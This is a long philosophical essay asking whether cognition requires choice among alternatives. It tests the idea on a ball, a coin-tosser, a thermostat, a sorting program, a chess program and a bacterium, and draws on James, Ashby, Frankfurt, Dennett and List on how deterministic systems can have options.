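# Does Cognition Require Choice? Action Spaces, Selection and Deterministic Algorithms

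## What the requirement says, and six cases to test it on

Cognition is what a system does when it takes in information and uses it to guide its behaviour, which includes perceiving, remembering, learning and deciding. Humans and dogs plainly do these things, but people have long disputed whether bacteria, plants, thermostats or computer programs do any of them. One proposal for settling the dispute is to require that a cognitive system make choices.

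The proposal sets three conditions for cognition. The system must have alternatives, meaning several things it could do in its situation. It must select among them in a way that is not random. And the selection must be better by some standard, so that it can be right or wrong. These conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient, and a defender of the requirement can also ask for memory or learning.

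Deterministic algorithms are the hard case. A program that sorts a list follows rules that fix every step once it has the list, so it seems to have nothing to choose between. But a chess program also follows fixed rules, and people who lose to one readily say that it chose to give up a knight.

### What each clause excludes

The alternatives clause excludes anything with only one possible output, such as a siren with its switch stuck on. To apply the clause, one has to specify the system's action space, which is the set of things it could do in a given situation under a stated description of the system. The number of options depends heavily on that description. A chess program playing White has twenty possible first moves under the rules of the game, but the same program described as a circuit with a known voltage at every point has only one possible next state.

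The requirement that selection be non-random excludes a device that tosses a coin to choose between two outputs. "Random" here means that the output is unrelated to the device's situation or to any goal. A system meets the requirement if its policy, the rule that takes it from its situation to an action, makes the action depend on the situation. The rule can be written down or merely embodied in the system.

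A system is deterministic if its complete state at one time, together with its inputs, fixes its next state. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), formalised this in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) as a set M of states and a mapping from M into M, which carries each state to exactly one successor. A machine with inputs has a separate mapping for each input. An ordinary software random-number generator fits this definition, so a device that takes its moves from one can be deterministic and still pick blindly.

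*Free will is compatible with randomness* (Calude, Kroon and Poznanovic, 2016) argues that a choice can be both free and random, whereas many philosophers think that chance rules out control. The argument uses a two-stage definition of free choice and treats randomness as a property of outcomes rather than of the process that produces them. The result holds only if free will is possible at all. It also does little to support counting the coin-tosser as cognitive, since the coin-tosser's outputs still don't track anything.

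The last clause excludes systems whose selections are non-random but no good. A machine that works through its options in alphabetical order does not select at random, but its picks are no better than any others. A thermostat with crossed wires, which heats a hot room, does reliably worse than chance. The last clause makes the middle one strictly redundant, since a system that consistently does better than chance cannot be selecting at random. The middle clause is still worth keeping because it separates a system that ignores its situation from one that responds to it badly.

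### Where the clauses come from

The requirement combines ideas from psychology, cybernetics and early artificial intelligence. The people who developed these ideas were mostly working on other problems.

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James contrasts iron filings with Romeo. If a card covers a magnet's poles, the filings press against it for ever instead of going round, but Romeo climbs the wall that separates him from Juliet. Similarly, air bubbles stay trapped under an upturned jar of water, while a frog in the same place explores until it finds the rim. James describes the difference as "the fixed end, the varying means", and he makes the pursuit of future ends, together with a choice of means, the "mark and criterion of the presence of mentality". Later papers often turn this into a definition of intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means.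 That paraphrases the examples fairly, but James states a criterion of mentality, and it includes the word "choice".

James looks for evidence of choice in what happens when conditions change. He reports a stock experiment on a headless frog with acid on its right knee. The frog wipes the acid off with its right foot, and when the experimenter amputates that foot, it will often use the left. The physiologist Eduard Pflüger and the philosopher George Henry Lewes reasoned that a mere mechanism would have kept waving the stump, just as a trigger fires only its own barrel. James declines to say whether they were right about the frog, but he says that in intelligent agents the idea of the unrealised end helps to determine the activity. That is a much stronger claim than that the activity adapts, and an experiment on a headless frog is awkward evidence for it.

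Half a century later the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow extended the idea to machines in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to wartime work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The paper calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose in this sense. A clock has none either, since it is orderly but not heading for any final state. A target-seeking torpedo does have a purpose, and signals from the target keep correcting its course, which engineers call negative feedback.

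Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that purposeful and purposeless systems alike are deterministic wherever determinism applies. They define purpose without reference to alternatives, though they mention, without developing the idea, that behaviour could also be classified by its degrees of freedom.

Ashby points out that any random source will produce every answer if it runs for long enough. A doodling child may write cos²x + sin²x = 1, and Ashby calculates that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out that equation in binary code over a hundred thousand times a second. The child isn't a mathematician, because the child would write "= 2" just as readily. Ashby argues that the selection deserves the admiration, and that the amount of selection depends on the number of alternatives. A man deciding between the only two plumbers he knows makes a one-bit selection. His secretary,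 who then finds the same plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, makes a selection of 15.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 50,000).

Ashby's *What is an intelligent machine?* adds that anything that selects better than chance does so because it has received and processed information. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he tentatively suggests that "intellectual power" may be equivalent to "power of appropriate selection". The source that comes closest to stating all three clauses together is a later gloss on his work by the communication theorist Klaus Krippendorff, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work. Krippendorff describes an intelligence amplifier as having one part that generates descriptions of alternative courses of action and another that selects the appropriate ones, better than chance, by an external criterion.

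Allen Newell and Herbert Simon treat selection as part of a search. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), their Turing Award lecture, a problem consists of a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and intelligence, for a system with limited resources, means "making wise choices of what to do next". If the solutions are scattered at random among the candidates, no system can do better than another except by luck, so there has to be a pattern that the system can detect and use.

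One of Newell and Simon's examples challenges the alternatives clause. To solve AX + B = CX + D, a program can subtract CX from both sides, then subtract B, then divide by A − C. It never tries a wrong step, so its search tree has one branch at every point. Newell and Simon still credit the procedure with "considerable intelligence", because a solver without its built-in knowledge would have needed a long search. They make the same point about chess, where programs of the time grew trees of up to a million branches and grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. If they are right, the alternatives can be part of the task, as the other expressions a solver might have written, even if the solver never produces them. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) turns the comparison with blind search into a measure.

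### Cognition and its neighbours

James wrote about mentality, and Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote about purpose. Ashby wrote about intelligence, as did Newell and Simon. Others who discuss choice write about agency or free will. These terms overlap enough that a writer can argue about one and, without noticing, draw a conclusion about another.

Intelligence is how well a system solves problems, so it comes in degrees, and a cognitive system may be quite stupid. Agency is the capacity to act on the world in pursuit of goals. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe it as a profile over seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Two of these resemble the requirement. Representation, as they define it, covers the array of behaviours available to the system, and decision-making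 covers selecting among behaviours by expected value or some other criterion. On this account, a motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any agency. A sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to anchor on a reef, has a little. A grain of sand in a current has none, even if it follows a similar path. Their account therefore allows for systems with a bit of choice, whereas a system either meets the three clauses, taken literally, or doesn't.

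Free will is roughly the control over one's actions that would make one responsible for them, and accounts of it tend to include conditions beyond the requirement discussed here. *Neurocognitive free will* (Hills, 2019) lists access to unpredictability, the tuning of that unpredictability to goals, deliberation by search over internal representations, and a role for a consciously constructed self. Deliberating in the service of goals is close to the requirement. Unpredictability is an addition, and so is consciousness, since a system could meet all three clauses of the requirement without having any experiences.

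### Four meanings of "genuine"

Someone who denies that a sorting program chooses will usually say that it has no genuine choice. "Genuine" can mean at least four things.

The requirement can mean that the physical future is open, so that the system could have done something else even with everything up to that moment exactly as it was. *The Free Will Function* (2012) gives a precise version, in which a free agent can perform an action that does not inevitably follow from all the information available in principle at any earlier time. Being unpredictable isn't enough, since that may only reflect our ignorance. Such an agent cannot exist in a universe whose laws allow only one next state for each state.

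The requirement can mean that the system would have acted otherwise in slightly different circumstances. James's frog meets it, since the frog swims straight up when nothing is in the way and goes down and around when there is a jar. Taken alone, this condition is easy to meet, because a ball that starts an inch to the left also takes a different path. Unlike the ball, the frog changes its path while keeping the same goal.

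The requirement can mean that the system has options at the level of beliefs, goals and abilities, which is the level at which it is an agent. For example, a woman who knows the rules of chess and wants to win can move her bishop or her rook. That description of her leaves both moves open, regardless of what a complete description of her atoms would imply.

Or it can mean that the system represents several actions internally and compares them. The computer scientist John McCarthy uses this sense of choice in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005). He describes a person as choosing the action that appears to have the most preferred consequences, and holds that in a determinist theory the mechanism that chooses is itself determinist. While it works out what to do, the mechanism uses a non-determinist theory as a computational device, treating several actions as possible for the purposes of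 the calculation.

These meanings can't be ranked from weak to strong. A device that outputs heads or tails based on the decay of a radioactive atom has an open future, if standard quantum physics is right, but it doesn't compare options. A chess program compares thousands of positions, yet it may have no open future.

### The six cases

Two of the cases, a ball rolling downhill and a coin-tossing device, are there because almost everyone wants to exclude them. The device uses radioactive decay, so that its results aren't deterministic. A thermostat turns the heating on below a set temperature and off above it. The sorting program goes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbouring numbers that are out of order until none are. The chess program generates the legal moves, searches some way ahead along each, scores the positions it reaches and plays the move with the best score. The bacterium,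 *Escherichia coli*, swims in fairly straight runs separated by tumbles that leave it pointing in a more or less random direction. It tumbles less often when food grows more concentrated along a run, so it drifts towards the food.

| Case | Alternatives | Non-random selection | Better by some standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolling downhill | No | Disputed: regular, but perhaps not selection | No |
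| Coin-tossing device | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | Disputed: two outputs, one per temperature | Yes | Disputed: the standard is its owner's |
| Sorting program | Disputed: swap or leave, but the rule fixes which | Yes | Disputed: the standard is its user's |
| Chess program that searches | Disputed: it lists its moves, but its future may be closed | Yes | Disputed: the standard comes from the game and the programmers |
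| Swimming bacterium | Disputed: run or tumble, but chemistry may settle which | Disputed: random direction, non-random timing | Yes: finding food helps it survive |

The ball's cell is marked as disputed because Ashby used the word "selection" so broadly. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, every determinate machine selects, because it starts with many possible states and ends up in one of a few basins, the groups of states that lead to the same resting place or cycle. A ball released anywhere on a hillside with three valleys ends up in one of the three. If that counts as selection, so does the behavior of every deterministic system that settles down, and the word no longer distinguishes Romeo from the filings. Ashby also used the word in a narrower sense, in which one part of a machine keeps rejecting the states of another part until an acceptable one turns up. That sense is more useful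 here, and the ball doesn't select in that sense.

In Ashby's thermostat example, a water bath needs correcting 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year. Each correction is a choice between raising and lowering the temperature, which is one bit of selection. If building the thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the builder gets about 36 times as much back in a year. So Ashby counts raising and lowering as two alternatives, though a working thermostat will do only one of them at any given temperature. His calculation also leaves it unclear whether the thermostat selects or merely carries out its builder's selection.

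The same doubt applies to both programs, but they differ in a way the table doesn't show. The sorting program compares two numbers and then acts, without ever comparing the options of swapping and not swapping. The chess program generates moves it will not play and rejects them because of the positions they lead to. Both programs are deterministic, so anyone who says that only the chess program chooses needs a reason other than determinism.

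## Whether cognition needs alternatives at all

Whether a sorting program has alternatives matters only if a cognitive system must have them. Several arguments support this requirement, but they support different versions of it, and some versions are much weaker than the alternatives clause.

### Arguments for the clause

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith holds that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with complexity in its environment. That suggests an argument for the clause:

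1. Cognition evolved because it controls behaviour.
2. Behaviour that can take only one form leaves nothing to control.
3. So a cognitive system must have more than one thing it could do.

The premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A heart's function is to pump blood, but a heart that has stopped is still a heart. Similarly, cognition may have evolved because it helped animals that had several options, but an animal could keep its cognition after losing those options.

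Another argument uses the measure of information Ashby applied to his plumbers, by which a signal with only one possible value carries zero bits. So if cognition means using information to guide behaviour, a system whose behaviour never varies has no cognition.

This only shows that behaviour must vary from one situation to another. A thermostat's output carries information about the temperature even though it does only one thing at any given temperature. If it sometimes heated and sometimes didn't at the same temperature, its output would carry less information. The clause requires that a system have several possible actions in a given situation, and the argument from information doesn't support that.

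The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a more direct argument. He analyses what people do when they explain behaviour by beliefs and goals, and finds three steps:

1. They assume that the agent has a choice between several options.
2. They assume that it evaluates the options in the light of its goals, whether slowly and deliberately or fast and by instinct.
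3. They assume that it chooses one of them on that basis.

A political scientist who explains a vote assumes that the voter compared the parties, preferred one and could have picked another. List concludes that explanations of this kind presuppose alternatives. He adds, following the computer scientist Tim Miller, that good explanations usually answer a contrastive question, such as why a self-driving car kept going at a junction rather than stopping. An explanation that attributes options to the car has the right form to answer such a question.

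The point about contrast is weaker than it looks, because people can ask contrastive questions about anything. Someone can explain why a ball rolled into the left valley rather than the right one by saying that it started further to the left, without supposing that the ball had options.

The three steps are harder to dismiss, but it isn't clear that the options in them have to be real. Suppose a woman stays at home because she would rather read than go to a party, and she doesn't know that her front door has jammed. Her preference explains why she stayed, even though she couldn't have left. The explanation depends on her having believed she had two options and compared them.

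List is also writing about free will, and he applies the scheme sparingly. He accepts that a chess computer fits the format, since it considers the legal moves and picks the best by some objective function. But a plain rule that takes each board position to the next would explain it equally well, so he thinks crediting the computer with free will would be an over-interpretation. He treats the thermostat the same way. To turn his argument into one about cognition, we would have to add that only systems best explained by beliefs and goals are cognitive. That requirement would rule out much of what psychologists study, such as how the visual system finds the edges of objects.

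### Frankfurt's standby

The example of the woman behind the jammed door is a mild version of a case in Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). Frankfurt wanted to refute the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise.

In Frankfurt's first example, Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts on his earlier decision and the threat plays no part. Frankfurt thinks Jones is as responsible as he would have been without the threat. One could object that Jones did have an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty.

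Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to reveal his intentions. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide on something else, he will make sure that Jones decides on, and does, what Black wants. He might use a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain, and Frankfurt lets readers substitute any method they think would remove the alternative. Black can predict the decision because, say, Jones's face has always twitched before he decided on one of the two actions and never before he decided on the other.

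Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black never steps in. Jones could not have decided or acted differently. Frankfurt still thinks it would be unreasonable to excuse Jones, because everything happened just as it would have without Black. He adds that a machine programmed to do what Black does would work equally well in the example.

Frankfurt's conclusion is about moral responsibility, but his reasoning can be adapted to ask whether cognition needs alternatives. When Black is absent, Jones weighs the considerations and reaches a decision, which is a clear case of cognition. When Black is present, Jones weighs the same considerations in the same way, and Black contributes nothing to the process. So Jones is thinking in both situations, even though he has no alternative decision or action when Black is present.

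I would expect more people to accept this than accept Frankfurt's own conclusion.

It may well be unfair to blame someone for an act they could not have avoided, but fairness has no bearing on whether they were thinking.

A critic could reply that whether a process is cognitive depends partly on what it would do in other circumstances, and that Black changes this. But unless Black steps in, he leaves Jones's own workings unchanged, just as foam packed around a glass stops it from breaking without making it less brittle.

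*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls one well-known reply to Frankfurt the "flicker of freedom" response. Black needs some prior sign of what Jones will decide, and Jones could have given a different sign, so Jones keeps a thin alternative. Frankfurt grants that it is in a way up to Jones whether he acts on his own or through Black's intervention. A different sign, such as a twitch, is a weak basis for moral responsibility, but it matters more for cognition because it would have come from a different course of deliberation. Black rules out every other decision, but Jones can still lean one way or the other as he thinks.

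Whether Jones has alternatives therefore depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. Jones on his own has two options, while Jones and Black together have one. Similarly, a chess program still generates and scores twenty opening moves even if its operator would overrule all but one. A defender of the clause can accept Frankfurt's case by saying that a system's options are whatever its own mechanism could produce, regardless of what its surroundings would permit. The defender then gives up the claim that a cognitive system must actually be able to bring about more than one outcome.

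### Luther's refusal

A person's own character might also remove their alternatives, without an outsider like Black. In 1521 the imperial assembly at Worms asked Martin Luther to renounce his criticisms of the Roman Catholic Church. He refused, and supposedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Daniel Dennett argues in *Elbow Room* (1984) that we regard the refusal as free even though Luther apparently could not have done anything else. For Dennett, it is enough for freedom that the act was Luther's own.

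List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. *Two intuitions about free will* (Rabinowicz and List, 2014) makes this reply precise. It represents an agent's life as a path h through a set of psychological states, with hₜ as the part of the path up to time t. The agent can do otherwise at t if the laws governing the agent allow two paths that share hₜ and then separate. An endorsement function then picks out the continuations of hₜ that the agent endorses. On this model, recanting and refusing were both possible continuations for Luther, but he endorsed only refusing. He could therefore have done otherwise, though not with endorsement.

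In *Two intuitions about free will: Some afterthoughts* (2024), Rabinowicz still thinks the proposal was on the right track but says the branching model needs revision. The distinction between what an agent can do and what it can do with endorsement doesn't depend on the details of the model. Decision theorists already distinguish the actions that are feasible for an agent from those that are rational for it.

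The distinction is useful for cognition because any system that selects decisively is in Luther's position. A chess program with twenty legal moves will play only one of them if it scores that move clearly highest. If the clause required several options that a system could take by its own standard, the program would fail because it is good at choosing. So the clause has to count options that the system would never take. Whether a deterministic system can have such options is a further question, which List answers by distinguishing levels of description.

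### Thinking without acting

A person who has lost control of every muscle, including those that move her eyes, can still remember her childhood, add numbers and wonder what is for dinner. If the clause is about outward behaviour, she would not count as a cognitive system, because she has no bodily actions to choose between. That is a good reason to reject this version of the clause.

It would be odd to say that she counts as a thinker only because she or her ancestors could once move. That history might explain how she came to have a mind, but she is doing the arithmetic now.

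Perception and memory raise a different difficulty, because they often involve no choice even in people who can move. Someone who looks at a table and sees a cup on it doesn't select that experience from a range of options. A fluent English speaker who overhears an English sentence usually can't help understanding it. Recall can be involuntary too, as when a smell reminds someone of a kitchen they haven't thought about for years. Marco Facchin, in *Why can't we say what cognition is*, uses recall as an example of something everyone agrees is cognitive, in contrast to sneezing. A choice requirement for cognition would be hard to defend if it excluded recall.

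List mentions a hypothetical passive "experience machine", which has subjective experiences without choosing or controlling anything, to separate consciousness from free will. If such a machine also recognised faces and remembered them from one day to the next, it would do a good deal of what psychologists study as cognition, still without making any choices.

### Moving the options inside

The main reply to these cases is that the action space can be internal. The paralysed woman can carry on with her sum or give it up, attend to a noise in the corridor or ignore it, and pursue one explanation of the noise before another. These are actions, and she can do them well or badly. For example, if she is trying to work out who is outside, it is better to listen to the footsteps than to the radiator.

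This reply is convincing in her case. It wouldn't answer Frankfurt on its own, because Black controls Jones's decision as well as his movements, and could presumably control his attention too. But a defender who has already located Jones's options in his own mechanism can locate his options for attention there as well.

The reply is less convincing for perception and memory. A defender might say that the visual system selects one of the many interpretations that fit an image, or that memory selects one of thousands of stored items. This is sometimes a fair description. A person asked for the capital of Australia may think of Sydney, reject it and settle on Canberra. But when she recalls her own name, no other name need come to mind. We can still say that her memory could have produced a different name, but it is not obvious what this adds to saying that her memory contains other names.

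If every process with several possible internal states has an internal action space, then almost everything has one, including the ball rolling downhill, which Ashby's broad use of "selection" also covered. Chis-Ciure and Levin hold that biological systems search through spaces of gene activity, physiology and anatomy as well as through physical space, and that the observer defines these spaces. But they also require that the evaluation of states reflect goals inherent to the system, and that cognitive descriptions lead to new discoveries and new abilities to intervene. These restrictions are sensible, but neither comes from the alternatives clause, so the ball is now excluded by the clause about a standard and by the practical value of the description.

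A stricter rule would count an internal alternative only if the system produces it, or at least gives it some weight, before settling on something else. This rule excludes the ball, which a looser one admits, and includes the woman's thoughts about Sydney and Canberra. But it also excludes some ordinary cognition, such as her effortless recall of her own name, as well as Newell and Simon's equation solver, which never tries a wrong step.

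The defender's best reply is to apply the requirement to whole systems rather than to each process within them. On this view, a cognitive system must select among options somewhere, and its perceptions and memories count as cognitive because they can inform those selections. Seeing a cup is cognitive because the person can use what she sees to decide whether to drink. This fits Godfrey-Smith's idea about the function of cognition, and it allows the paralysed woman to count as a cognitive system and her automatic memories to count as cognitive. But it also implies that the passive machine that recognises and remembers faces has no cognition. Some people will accept that and others will find it absurd, and it is hard to see what further fact about the machine would settle the matter.

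### Definitions that leave choice out

Several recent definitions of cognition don't settle whether it needs alternatives. They don't mention choice, and they disagree about where cognition is found.

According to Facchin, Fred Adams and Rebecca Garrison hold that cognition requires personal-level reasons, reasons that belong to the whole agent and not to some part of its brain. This comes close to requiring alternatives, since a reason to do something is normally a reason to do it rather than something else. But Frankfurt's Jones acts for his own reasons with only one outcome open to him, so defining cognition by reasons doesn't require open alternatives. Facchin objects that Adams and Garrison give no argument for their condition, and that no research tradition in cognitive science seems even to mention personal-level reasons.

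In a 2018 paper, as Chis-Ciure and Levin summarise it, Adams holds that cognition in his full sense requires internal states that represent things, represent them under one aspect rather than another, and can be wrong. For example, a person can think of Venus as the morning star without thinking of it as the evening star, and she can mistake an aeroplane for Venus. This requirement fits perception and memory more easily than the choice requirement does, because a memory can be false whether or not anyone chose to have it. Representation does need some variation, since an internal state that stayed the same whatever happened would carry no information, but a system can vary in what it represents without selecting among options.

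Pamela Lyon defines cognition as the mechanisms an organism has for "becoming familiar with, valuing, and interacting productively with features of its environment" to meet needs such as survival and reproduction. Valuing and productive interaction resemble the clause about a standard. The bacterium is a good candidate for cognition on this definition, and Chis-Ciure and Levin cite evidence from cells and tissues to support such a broad view. The chess program doesn't qualify, whatever alternatives it has, because it isn't an organism.

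Researchers who share a theory can still disagree about whether alternatives matter to cognition. Facchin describes two definitions from active inference, a framework that models organisms as bringing about sensory states consistent with their own continued existence. Corcoran and colleagues define cognition as a sophisticated kind of counterfactual inference, which means working out what would happen under conditions that don't hold, and not all living things do this. Kiverstein and Sims define it as a form of anticipation that all living things exhibit. Counterfactual inference is a natural way to compare options, but an organism could anticipate what is coming without comparing anything.

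Facchin argues that this sort of disagreement has no solution at present. His target is the "mark of the cognitive", a set of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for cognition. People want to use such a mark to decide which systems are cognitive, which research traditions are worth pursuing and which disciplines belong to cognitive science. He considers two things that a mark might capture.

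Facchin doubts that there is a single everyday concept of cognition for a definition to capture. In one study, Italian secondary school students were more inclined than Japanese students to attribute mental properties to artefacts, and less inclined to attribute them to animals and natural phenomena. In a Swiss survey, 44 per cent of people thought robots were genuinely intelligent and 56 per cent thought they weren't. Leading psychological theories also don't define concepts by necessary conditions. On one such theory, people classify something as a bird because it has enough typical features, none of which is essential. Even if the everyday concept had a definition, there would be little reason to expect it to guide a science.

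Alternatively, a mark might capture a scientific kind, as the definition of strontium does in chemistry. But cognitive science consists of competing traditions, which treat cognition as symbol manipulation, the activity of neural networks, or a self-organising process that may extend beyond the brain, among other things. Each tradition leads to its own mark, and some of these marks contradict each other, so we can't accept them all. Joining them with "or" wouldn't help us choose which tradition to pursue. Experiments are unlikely to decide between the traditions, because their followers disagree about which findings are evidence about cognition. Arguments haven't settled the matter either, since there are still behaviourists despite Noam Chomsky's very influential attack on behaviourism.

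Facchin's conclusion applies only to the current state of the science, and he allows that a single mark may emerge later. It also concerns complete definitions, whereas the choice requirement gives only necessary conditions. The competing traditions could all agree that cognition needs alternatives while disagreeing about everything else, but the definitions above show no such agreement. Facchin also objects to philosophers who lay down a necessary condition because it seems obvious to them. The alternatives clause is open to that objection, since much of its appeal comes from the feeling that a chess player chooses and a ball doesn't.

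The counterexamples also rest on intuitions, but some of these are firmer than others. People disagree about the passive machine, but hardly anyone doubts that recall is cognitive or that a paralysed person can think. Any acceptable version of the clause has to fit those two cases, so it must allow internal options and must not require a choice in every cognitive process. A more modest claim would be that decisions require alternatives, since part of what "deciding" means is selecting from several options. On that claim, a sorting program without alternatives decides nothing, though it might still be cognitive for some other reason.

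## How a deterministic system can have alternatives

A deterministic system has only one possible next state, so it seems to fail the alternatives clause. If a system's current state allows several next states, nothing about the system explains why it enters one rather than another. That looks like chance, which the non-random selection clause excludes. Together, the two clauses might exclude every system.

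The same dilemma arises for people in debates about free will, where philosophers call the half about chance the problem of luck. Carstensen (2021), in *Freedom and Chance*, considers this half more pressing today because neuroscientists commonly model brain processes as probabilistic.

But a system can use chance to generate options without selecting among them by chance. Hills describes the hungry cats that the psychologist Edward Thorndike locked in puzzle boxes. The cats began by trying more or less random actions, but they kept the ones that worked, so with experience they became more systematic and escaped faster. People can also control how unpredictable they are. When experimenters ask people for a random sequence of numbers, the sequence becomes more predictable if they have to attend to a second task at the same time, which suggests that being unpredictable takes effort.

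This helps with systems that contain some chance. The sorting program contains none, so if it has alternatives, "could" must mean something compatible with having only one possible next state. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed four such meanings.

### What it would have done if it had chosen to

Suppose a woman takes the bus to work, and her state that morning made it certain that she would choose the bus. Even so, if she had chosen to walk, her legs would have carried her there. In *Ethics* (1912), the philosopher G. E. Moore suggested that this may be all we mean when we say she could have walked. Determinism doesn't rule out this kind of alternative, because the claim is about a situation that never arose.

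J. L. Austin attacked the analysis in *Ifs and Cans* (1956) with the example of a golfer who misses a very short putt and says he could have holed it. The golfer did try, and he is talking about the conditions as they were, so he doesn't mean that he would have holed it if he had tried or if the conditions had been different. If the golfer is right, a person can have the ability to do something even when they would fail if they chose to do it and tried.

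The analysis also fails in the other direction, by attributing an ability to someone who seems to lack it. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man who has a pathological aversion to the red sweets in a bowl in front of him, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would succeed. But he can't bring himself to make that choice, so it is odd to say that he could have taken one.

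*Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List, 2011) adapts a logical test from Lehrer that makes the same point. Suppose that the man doesn't try to take a sweet, and that he can't take one unless he tries. It follows that he can't take one, but not that he would fail if he tried. So "he can take one" and "he would succeed if he tried" have different meanings.

Some philosophers appeal instead to a general disposition to succeed when one tries. List replies with the example of a pianist who can usually play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes under the pressure of an audition. She still has the disposition, but she can do little at the audition to play better. List (2022), in *Mechanical Choices*, also considers the conditional analysis too weak to support legal responsibility, even in the amended form that the legal theorist Michael S. Moore defends.

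A more basic problem is that the analysis can't test whether a machine chooses, because it already mentions choosing. It describes what a chooser could have done, but not which systems are choosers. We could remove the word and say that the sorting program would have left two numbers alone if they had already been in order. But the ball would also pass that test, because it too would have behaved differently in different conditions.

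### What it does in slightly different circumstances

Austin's golfer claims he could have succeeded under exactly the same conditions, but in a deterministic world those conditions guarantee a miss. The philosopher Julian Baggini, quoted in *Julian Baggini on free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2022), accepts that in one sense we could never literally have done otherwise. He still thinks the idea that we could have is neither meaningless nor useless.

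In *Who's Afraid of Determinism?* (2002), Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett go further. They think the golfer's remark can be literally true, because "could" has never meant "could under exactly the same conditions". They distinguish two ways of deciding whether something was possible. The narrow method is to consider only worlds identical to ours up to the moment in question, which under determinism leaves only our own. The broad method is to include worlds that differ slightly, for example in the golfer's grip or the lie of the grass. If he holes the putt in many of those, he could have holed it.

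There is a good practical argument for the broad method. Austin himself says that further experiments may confirm the golfer's belief. Those experiments would be more putts, and no two putts happen under exactly the same conditions. Testing an ability therefore always involves varying the circumstances, even if unintentionally.

In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Dennett applies the idea to two chess programs that play each other many times on a deterministic computer. The games differ because the programs use pseudo-random numbers, which a fixed rule generates. Suppose one program loses a game in which it never castled. An exact replay would end in the same loss, but the broad method examines what the program does from nearly the same state. The program could have castled if it considers castling and does so when the pseudo-random numbers are slightly different, but not if its rules exclude the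 move from consideration. A programmer who wants to improve the program needs to know which is true.

It is hard to say how different the circumstances may be. If they may differ enough, a man with a broken leg counts as having been able to run for the bus, since he runs in worlds where he didn't fall downstairs that morning. List finds the broad method somewhat ad hoc for this reason.

It also matters what varies. When a sorting program compares 5 with 3, it swaps them despite small changes in its circuits' voltages, because its designers built the circuits to tolerate such changes. To prevent the swap, we would have to give the program different numbers, which would change the situation that the alternatives clause holds fixed. Varying the chess program's pseudo-random numbers comes closer to satisfying the clause, because the position on the board stays the same.

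### What its description leaves open

List's own proposal gives a more principled answer to how much may vary. It starts from the fact that we can describe the same system in more or less detail.

A micro-state is a system's complete physical state. If a fixed rule always takes a system from micro-state 1 to B and from micro-state 2 to C, the system is deterministic. But 1 and 2 may both count as the same macro-state, A, just as many arrangements of molecules count as the same temperature. At the macro level of description, a system in A can go to either B or C.

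List makes this exact with paths through states, as in his and Rabinowicz's model of Luther, but here each path is a history of the whole world. Under determinism, any two physical histories that agree up to some time agree forever. A mapping σ takes each physical state to the corresponding agential state, which describes the agent and its surroundings in the terms of a theory of agency, such as beliefs and goals. Each physical history therefore has a matching agential history. Two physical histories that never share a state can have agential histories that agree up to a certain time and then separate. At that time, both continuations are agentially possible. As LSE's *The naturalistic case for free will part 3* (2019) explains, this can happen because different micro-states can give rise to the same macro-state.

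The mathematics shows only that physical determinism is compatible with several agential possibilities, so List still needs a reason to think these possibilities matter. He argues that we should believe in whatever our best theories of a subject refer to, and that our best theories of human behaviour refer to options. Adding or removing an option can change what these theories predict, even if nobody would have picked that option. List thinks this is hard to understand unless the agent could have chosen the option, at least in a thin sense.

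List also appeals to the linguist Angelika Kratzer's analysis of "can". On her account, what someone can do is always relative to some set of facts, which the context usually supplies. For example, a traveller can fly from London to Paris given the available transport, but perhaps not given her bank balance. Kratzer describes a judge who wonders whether a murderer could have acted otherwise. A philosopher tells the judge that the question makes no sense, because given the whole situation the man could only have done what he did. But the judge did not mean "given the whole situation". List thinks the judge meant something like "given what he was like as an agent".

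One could object that the extra possibilities only reflect an observer's ignorance, because someone who knew that the system was in micro-state 1 would know that B would follow.

This is partly right. State A sometimes leads to B and sometimes to C, and that would still be true if everyone knew the micro-state. To that extent the possibilities don't depend on ignorance. But a system in micro-state 1 will not reach C, because it would have had to be in micro-state 2 to do so.

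Peck argues in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism* that List remains committed to a hypothetical kind of possibility, despite trying to distance himself from it. The toy system supports this, since "it could have gone to C" is true only because the system would have gone there from a different micro-state. List's proposal is then close to Taylor and Dennett's, except that it lets the circumstances vary in any way as long as the agential state stays the same. Gebharter (2019) makes a more damaging charge in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, that physical determinism does rule out doing otherwise at the agential level. He argues for this with a simple probabilistic model based on assumptions that he thinks List must accept.

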